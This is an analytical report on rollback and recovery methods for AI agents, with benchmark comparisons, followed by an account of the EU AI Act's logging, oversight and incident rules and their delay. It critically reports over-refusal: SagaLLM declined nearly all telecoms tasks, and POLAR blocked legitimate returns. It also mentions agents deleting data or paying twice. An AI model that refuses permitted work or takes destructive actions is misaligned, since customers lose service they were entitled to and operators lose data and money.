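*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) gives the language model a larger role by having it plan the task in advance and pair each step with a compensating step. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the third, second and first, in that order.

SagaLLM also records which steps depend on others and the model's reasons for its decisions, because models tend to lose details in a long conversation. In one example, a traffic alert disrupts a journey before a wedding, and the system uses the record to identify which later errands it has to replan. Separate validation agents check the work, since models are poor at finding their own mistakes.

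When the model plans the compensating steps in advance, a person can read them before the agent acts. But the model may choose the wrong compensating step or give it the wrong inputs. If something happens that the plan did not cover, the model has to write a new plan, which can contain new errors.

### Results on two benchmarks

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with two plain agents built with LangGraph, a common toolkit for agents. One had no special instructions, and the other had a prompt that explained how to recover from failures. Most tests used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three runs of each problem.

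The comparison with SagaLLM needs some caution because Perera and colleagues could not get its published code to work. They wrote to Chang and Geng, received no reply, and repaired the code themselves, following the paper as closely as they could.

The first benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Perera and colleagues altered its tools so that some calls to them failed.

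| Domain | Plain agent | With recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecoms | 45% | Not reported | 100% | 99% |

These success rates include runs where the agent declined the task and left no side effects. In telecoms, SagaLLM fully completed 2% of the tasks, compared with 99% for RAC. SagaLLM's perfect score therefore came almost entirely from declining, which is safe but would leave nearly every case for staff to handle. RAC did more work, so it used 176,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), compared with SagaLLM's 100,000, and took nearly twice as long.

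The second benchmark, REALM-Bench, contains harder planning problems, such as scheduling and disaster relief. It has no tools, so Perera and colleagues built them. In the five original tasks they chose, the instructions mention every failure that might occur. The plain agent succeeded in all 15 runs of these tasks, so they are little help in judging the value of a recovery system. The paper also gives conflicting results for RAC on one of these tasks, with three successes out of three in one table and one out of three in another.

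Three new tasks are more informative, because their instructions don't mention the failures.

| What goes wrong | Plain agent | With recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

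RAC did best, but three runs is a very small sample. A system that succeeds 37% of the time would still succeed in all three runs about one time in twenty.

The flight task is the closest to reversing a batch, because the agent must cancel two successful bookings when the third fails. RAC's results list 15 compensating actions for this task. Even if that is the total for all three runs, only six were needed, two per run. Perhaps the agent kept rebooking the flights after each rollback.

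Perera and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. All four systems, including RAC, failed the flight task every time, but the plain agent now passed the task with permanent breakdowns in all three runs. Perera and colleagues blame hallucination for the worse results, but with so few runs, some of the changes could be due to chance.

The paper claims that RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better than "state-of-the-art LLM-based recovery approaches" in time and token use on complex problems, but its tables show a much wider range against SagaLLM.

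| Tasks | SagaLLM's tokens divided by RAC's | SagaLLM's time divided by RAC's |
|---|---|---|
| Five original REALM-Bench tasks | 1.7 to 26 | 8 to 43 |
| Temporary breakdowns | 7.9 | 30 |
| Permanent breakdowns | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Flight bookings | 0.5 | 2.3 |

RAC was faster in every row but used twice as many tokens on the flight bookings. It also used more tokens than the plain agent on three of the five original tasks, which the plain agent had solved.

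SagaLLM's high overhead came from replanning. In an extra run of the permanent breakdown task without limits, it went through ten rounds of replanning, 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions and 5 million tokens before it gave up. In a real business, each of those actions could have been a cancelled order or a message to a customer. Any system that compensates automatically should therefore stop and call a person after a set number of compensating actions.

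### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

RAC determines whether it can offset an action only when it starts a rollback. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) instead sorts actions into four classes in advance.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Has an exact inverse | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
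| Compensable | Has an offset but no exact inverse | Booking a ticket and cancelling it for a fee |
| Irreversible | Has no offset, or only one at a prohibitive cost | Settling a financial transaction |

"Idempotent" usually describes an action that has no further effect when repeated. Zhai and colleagues use it more narrowly, for actions that change nothing at all.

An action's class can depend on the circumstances. A flight may be refundable for only 24 hours, and deleting a Railway storage volume was reversible when done from the dashboard but not when done through the command PocketOS's agent used. *L3M* (2026), which sets a limit on undoing for each type of action, has a separate class for cases where software can restore the agent's own work but outsiders may already have seen the result. An agent that publishes a price list by mistake, for example, can take it down, but a competitor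 may have a copy.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it still can't recall an email it has sent. To make more actions recoverable, a company has to change the tools, for instance by adding a cancel function, or change the order of the work. *Cordon* (2026) takes the second approach, holding back irreversible effects until it can check the whole task. An AI travel agent built this way would find a flight, a hotel and a car before paying for any of them. This doesn't work if a later step needs the result of an earlier one, as when a visa application requires a paid ticket.

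Zhai and colleagues also propose a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. The ratio is easy to calculate, but it doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with nine search tools and one payment tool scores 0.9, even if it makes 500 payments a day.

Their own system uses the classes when a user changes the request halfway through a task. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, goes back to the step before it, and replans from there. In one run, a user switched from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue, and the system kept eight completed steps and compensated for one.

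In 1,008 runs on simulated tools, divided among five methods, Zhai and colleagues compared this partial rollback with restarting from scratch. A language model rated the results at 3.07 out of 5 for the partial rollback and 3.17 for the restart, too small a difference to matter. The partial rollback discarded an average of 0.8 completed steps and the restart 11.4, so a company using partial rollback would disturb fewer bookings and send fewer corrections. It would not save on computing, because the partial rollback used more tokens (137,000 against 117,000).

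### Showing users what they can't undo

People who give work to an agent also need to know which class each action belongs to. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, an interface for agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. It classifies each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible.

Suppose a user asks an agent to postpone a meeting by a day. In TaskVM, the user can set the new date as the desired result and mark a flight booking as something the agent must not change. If the user later asks for a rollback, a dialog shows which steps TaskVM would restore and flags the effects it can't offset automatically. TaskVM can move the calendar entry back, but it can only send a correction for an announcement that has already been sent. It locks irreversible items and shows the reason.

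TaskVM uses a separate verifier, rather than the agent's own report, to decide whether a task is finished. The verifier checks fresh screenshots to confirm that the requested changes appear and the protected items have not changed. It runs on the same model as the agent, so the two may miss some of the same errors.

Yang and colleagues tested TaskVM on 36 tasks. It met every requirement in 21 of them, compared with 18 for an agent that acted directly and 17 for one that planned first. That lead could be due to chance, and TaskVM took more than twice as long as the direct agent. It restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that required it. The other agents did so in none of their eight, but they had no restore command.

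In a separate study, 37 people watched recordings of the same agent actions in TaskVM and in a chat interface. They felt more able to recover from errors with TaskVM and trusted it more. The study did not test whether recovery worked, and greater trust is helpful only if the interface's labels are right.

### POLAR's reversibility score

Labels can also stop an action before it happens. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 for how well the agent could undo it. A person first assigns each tool to one or more of five tiers.

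| Tier | How the agent can undo the action | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | With an exact inverse | w |
| 2 | Only while a condition holds, such as a deadline | w if it holds, otherwise 0 |
| 3 | With a compensating action that loses something | w × (1 − loss) |
| 4 | Not at all, because the action uses something up | 0 |
| 5 | Not at all, because the effect is outside the system | 0 |

Here w is the person's confidence in the assignment, between 0 and 1. A sequence of actions receives the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR rejects anything that scores below 0.80.

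Suppose w is 0.95 for booking a flight, and the loss from cancelling is 10%. The score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the booking goes ahead. With a loss of 20%, the score is 0.76 and POLAR blocks the booking. If the agent's plan also includes emailing the customer, the whole sequence scores 0.

POLAR blocks an action when it finds no way to undo it, whereas RAC assumes that such an action is harmless. POLAR's rule would have stopped the unrecoverable £1,000 payment, but it would also stop every correct payment of that kind. The score measures what share of the loss the agent could recover. It does not include the amount at stake or the chance that the action is wrong, both of which a company needs to decide which cases to send to a person.

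Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six models, most of them small. The figures below are average task scores for four of them, without and with POLAR.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

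Scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Weaker models scored higher on airline tasks, while the two strongest scored lower on both airline and retail tasks. In retail, POLAR stopped GPT-OSS 120B from processing returns of delivered goods 150 times, and many of those customers may have been entitled to a return.

It is also unclear whether the score produced the gains. Kang and colleagues tried a version for airline tasks that recognised only exact inverses. No airline tool had one, so this version blocked nearly every change the agent attempted. It improved Qwen3 8B's task score by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 from the full system. A weak agent may do better on these tasks when it changes less. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the task scores don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

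Asking for confirmation would be less disruptive than refusing. POLAR has a setting that does this, but Kang and colleagues withheld its comparative results because their records conflicted.

### Mistakes that no tool reports

Suppose a traveller asks for a trip on 12 December and the agent books everything for 12 November. Every tool reports success, so RAC's log shows only completed actions and nothing starts a rollback. RAC can run user-written checks on the results, but the failures in its tests came from tools that reported errors. The experiments differ in which errors a system must detect.

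| Work | What went wrong in the tests | Who or what had to notice |
|---|---|---|
| RAC | Tools failed | The tool reported it |
| SagaLLM | Events disrupted a plan | The system received the new information |
| Revisable by Design | The user changed the request | The user said so |
| TaskVM | The agent missed a change or altered protected items | The verifier |
| POLAR | The agent proposed an action with no good way back | POLAR, before the action |

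Only TaskVM's tests covered actions that ran without failing but were wrong, and its verifier could compare the screen with the user's stated requirements. None of these experiments tested errors discovered days later, like the duplicate payroll or the wrongly granted survivor benefits.

STRATUS, a system by Chen and colleagues for repairing faults in cloud services, detects some bad actions by their results. According to Kang and colleagues, it divides a repair into short transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. It then decides whether to keep the changes using a single measure of the problem's severity. If the changes have made the problem worse, an "Undo Agent" reverses the actions, starting with the most recent. Suppose a website is failing 40 requests a minute and the agent changes a setting. If the failures rise to 90, STRATUS restores the old setting, even though the command succeeded.

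Kang and colleagues describe this design but give no results for it. Its likely weak point is the choice of measure. If the agent deletes a backup while fixing the website, the failure rate won't change, so nothing would trigger STRATUS to undo the deletion. The design would be even harder to apply to invoices, because a company has no live figure that changes sharply when it pays the wrong bill.

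A tool can also report failure when its action has succeeded. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of 36 workflows and 36 faults, tests whether agents can recover from problems at different points before and after an action takes effect. In one example, a payment goes through but the reply is lost, as with the duplicate payroll. RAC might treat the timeout as a temporary fault and pay again. If it tried to roll back instead, it might lack the confirmation number it needs to request a refund. An idempotency key prevents the second payment, and a tool for looking up the payment's status would let RAC check whether there is anything to reverse.

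Mistakes found late are also a problem for *CoAgent* (2026), a system for several agents working at once. It keeps the information needed to reverse each action but deletes it when the agent's session ends successfully. This saves storage, but the system then can't reverse an error that a clerk finds the next morning. A company should keep undo instructions for at least as long as it usually takes to find errors.

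Ding and colleagues recommend linking each action to the stored information that justified it. Suppose an agent saves a supplier's new bank details from a fraudulent email and pays 30 bills to that account over two months. With the links, one search finds all 30 payments, even if some were made under a different supplier name.

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint can also cause new errors. Like Replit's agent after a rollback, the restored agent has no record of what it did after the checkpoint, so it may send a payment again. It may also regain a permission that someone has since withdrawn. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes ACRFence, a system that guards against both errors by checking a separate log of irreversible effects whenever it restores an agent.

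### Two agents changing the same record

Undoing an action is harder when several agents share data. Suppose a department has a budget of £10,000. Agent A reserves £1,000 for a trip, then agent B reserves £2,000 for equipment, which leaves £7,000. The trip is then cancelled. If the software restores the value from before A's reservation, the budget returns to £10,000 and B's reservation disappears. The correct repair is to add back £1,000, which gives £8,000.

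A company can avoid some conflicts by storing each change as a separate entry, as accountants do, instead of only the latest total. This doesn't help if a later change depends on an earlier one. Suppose A raises a product's price from £10 to £12 and B then applies a 10% discount, bringing it to £10.80. If A's change was a mistake, the price should be £9. Restoring £10 would lose the discount, and subtracting A's £2 would give £8.80. The software has to remove A's change and reapply B's discount to £10. If a customer has already bought the product at £10.80, a person may have to decide whether to refund the difference.

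*EvoUndo* (2026) measured this problem with changes to the software that surrounds an agent. The test made one change, then a second legitimate one, and tried to undo only the first. Restoring a full snapshot failed because it also erased the second change. Two more selective methods could keep the second change, but both did worse when the two changes affected the same part of the software. In one of these methods, a language model writes the undo program in advance. It never succeeded on a task where the other, a simpler method based on snapshots, failed.

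*CoAgent* tries to prevent such conflicts by giving each tool three parts: one saves what an undo will need, the second carries out the action and the third reverses it. Before a tool deletes a database, for example, its first part copies the database's structure and contents. Payments and external emails have no third part, so CoAgent blocks them until every agent ahead in its order has finished. By then, no earlier agent can roll back a change that the payment or email relied on. The wait delays these actions, and one stuck agent could hold up every later agent's payments unless a person or a time limit removes it.

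Undoing actions is also harder when agents hand work to other agents. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes nested labels, so that a system can undo one part of a task and leave the rest in place. If an agent planning a conference gives the catering to a second agent, the company could then cancel the catering without losing the venue. But the files, databases and web services the agents use would all have to recognise the same labels, and nobody has yet settled how.

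## What the European Union's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require organisations to log what some AI systems do and to give a person the power to stop those systems, but it will not require organisations to reverse the wrong decisions they find. These duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but an amendment in July 2026 delayed the duties until December 2027 or later.

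### Benefit claims and invoices

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift. Otherwise it is high-risk only if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing.

Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. A model that reads applications for housing support and recommends which ones a city should accept is therefore high-risk, as is one that selects payments to stop.

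Having a clerk sign each decision would not necessarily change that. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) describes draft European Commission guidance on employment decisions, which focuses on how much the system influences the decision in practice. A model with a narrow clerical task, such as sorting incoming forms by type, can be exempt if it does not profile people.

A company that uses a model to match invoices with orders and deliveries can let the model approve bills without taking on any of the high-risk duties, because Annex III does not list paying suppliers. If the company also used the model to rate its clerks' performance, that use would come under the employment heading and could bring those duties.

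The fixed-rule programs that granted survivor benefits in the United States and suspended payments in New Zealand would probably fall outside the Act even if a European government ran them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of an AI system, which requires that the system "infers" from its input how to produce an output. The Act's introduction excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The boundary is not sharp, because the 2026 amendment lists expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, among the types of AI. Still, a government could do the same harm with simpler software, and the Act would not require it to keep a log.

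### Providers and deployers

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An authority that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

| Control | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs | Build automatic logging into the system (Article 12) | None |
| Keeping logs | At least six months, if it controls them (Article 19) | At least six months, if it controls them (Article 26) |
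| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can override or stop it (Article 14) | Assign trained people with the authority to do so (Article 26) |
| Correction | Repair, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules (Article 20) | Suspend a system that may present a risk, and report it (Article 26) |
| Serious incidents | Report to the national authority (Article 73) | Tell the provider immediately, then the authority (Article 26) |

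Breaching most of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

Under Article 14, the person overseeing the system must be able to notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard, override or reverse its output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The provider has to work out which state is safe. For a benefits system, that may mean continuing to pay.

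Article 14 gives people the power to intervene, which is different from exception routing. It requires human checks before action only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm a match. An authority could therefore comply with Article 14 while letting an AI model grant claims from start to finish, as long as someone was able to step in. The power to override granted claims is of little use if that person never sees them.

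According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must suspend a system once they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, even if they have not proved a fault. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay.

### When an error is a serious incident

An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents* gives the general reporting deadline as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

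Many wrong benefit decisions would not clearly qualify. If the city's model refused more applications from one ethnic group, the provider would probably have to report it, because EU law forbids that kind of discrimination. If the model misread a decimal point and refused 200 people at random, the provider might conclude that no fundamental rights law had been broken. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system for harmful patterns, but it can serve that purpose only for errors that the definition includes.

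Article 73 also affects how a provider rolls back a system. A provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A cautious provider would stop the system, save a copy of the faulty version with its logs, notify the authorities, and only then restore the earlier version.

### What the logs must contain

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must capture events relevant to three purposes:

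- identifying situations where the system may present a risk, or where someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider to monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer to monitor it in use.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for a benefits model, so a log of crashes and unusual error rates might arguably satisfy Article 12 without showing which version of the model refused a particular person, or on what input. An authority that wants to find everyone affected by a fault needs the fuller action log, and should ask for it in its contract with the provider.

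### Six months and an error found after a year

Providers and deployers must keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, with a minimum of six months. For benefits that run for years, six months is hard to defend as appropriate.

Suppose the city's model wrongly refuses 100 applications a month and staff discover the fault after a year. If the city keeps logs for only six months, staff can use them to list about 600 of the 1,200 people affected, but would have to search the case files for the others. The American auditors who examined survivor benefits sampled claims granted up to August 2024 and briefed the department in March 2025. If the department had deleted its logs after six months, it would have had none left by then for any claim in the sample.

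Other laws sometimes require longer retention. German companies must keep invoices and similar accounting documents for eight years, and EU investment firms must keep data on their orders for five years. Banks and insurers must store their AI logs with the records they already keep under financial services law. The AI Act also requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years. But invoices and technical documentation do not show why a model made a particular decision, so a company can meet these duties and still have no record of the reason once the log is deleted.

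The Commission's AI Office, which supervises certain systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model, can impose fines up to five years after a breach ends. It can order a company to retain data, but that does not restore logs already deleted. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* therefore advises companies to consider the five-year limit when deciding how long to keep logs.

Data protection law, however, forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it. The city could meet both requirements by keeping a short record of each decision, with the case number, model version and reason, for as long as the applicant can appeal or the city can reclaim the money. It could delete copies of bank statements and medical letters much sooner.

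### No duty to reverse decisions or record escalation

No article of the Act requires an organisation to find and reverse its past decisions. Article 20 comes closest in its wording, but its "corrective actions" apply to the system. A recall under the Act means returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. The city could repair its model, satisfy Article 20, and leave 1,200 wrong refusals in place. Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to reverse an output but does not specify when they must do so.

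People affected by a system can complain to the national authority, and they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. An explanation may help someone win an appeal, but the appeal depends on national law.

The Act does not require a record of internal escalation either. Providers must have a quality management system that includes procedures for reporting serious incidents and sets out who is responsible for what. Public authorities and some companies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system, and describe their governance and complaints arrangements. These are plans made in advance, and an authority could have all of them without keeping an escalation log.

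A commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises deployers to keep evidence of the named reviewer, their authority, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This is sensible advice for proving that oversight is real, but the Act does not contain that list.

### The right to human intervention

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets the affected person start an exception route. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented.

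If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the organisation relies on a law, that law must include suitable safeguards. A benefit claimant's right to a human review therefore depends partly on what national legislators wrote.

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, and it covers fixed-rule software as well as AI. It does not apply when a person makes the decision, but merely signing off on a system's output does not count as making the decision. Europe's data protection authorities have advised that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

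This route catches different errors from those an organisation's own routing rules catch. Someone refused a loan has a reason to ask for a review, while someone who receives money by mistake usually doesn't. The organisation has a month, which it can extend in complex cases, to say what it has done about a request. Article 22 does not require it to suspend the decision during the review, so a family whose benefit has stopped could go without it until the review ends.

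### The new dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19, 20, 26 and 73 of the AI Act.

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as deciding benefit claims | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
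| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems for public authorities, with no significant design change | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Older systems in private use have no deadline unless their design changes significantly. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet the Act's logging duty. The exemption applies to each type and model, so a provider that has sold one copy before the deadline can go on selling identical ones. This gives companies a reason to launch early. The advantage may not last long, though, since replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change.

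The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 73, on incident reporting, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the article's starting date as 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Between those dates, providers seem to have a duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems, even though no system is legally classed as high-risk yet.

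The dates had not changed again by 20 November 2026, when Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advised companies not to plan on another extension. The duties will begin on these fixed dates even if the technical standards are late.

### Standards for logging

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that the EU has officially recognised. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, which would be useful for an article as general as Article 12. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still a draft, as was ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging.

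Report.az's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026) reported in October that Andres Ojaver, an Estonian data protection consultant, blamed the postponement partly on drawn-out work on harmonised standards. He also noted that member states were still setting up their supervisory authorities.

Guidance can fill part of the gap. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a guide to record-keeping under the Act, although following it does not create the same legal presumption. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must also publish guidance and a template for monitoring systems after release. That leaves providers three months to prepare before the Annex III duties begin.

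### The arguments over the delay

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules made it harder for Europe to compete, and that companies needed time to comply while legislators simplified the law. The Parliament and Council partly agreed. They wrote in their amendment that late standards and missing national authorities had made compliance more expensive than expected.

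In a joint letter that November, more than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions, including European Digital Rights, opposed the Commission's wider plans for digital law. They warned of the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history and objected to treating laws that protect people as red tape.

Late standards justify postponing only some of the duties. A provider that builds its logging before anyone has settled what the logs should contain may have to rebuild it. But an authority doesn't need a technical standard to keep existing logs for six months, or to name someone who can switch a system off. The amendment could have kept the original date for those two duties with little burden on the organisations that use AI. Instead, people who apply for benefits will wait at least 16 months longer for these protections, and up to four years if the authority uses an older system.

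Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the opposite direction. She argues that the Act regulates high-risk AI too heavily and that the EU has only gained time without fixing the problem. She has a point about logging, whether or not the Act is too strict, because Article 12 will be as vague in December 2027 as it was in 2024 unless the standards are ready by then.
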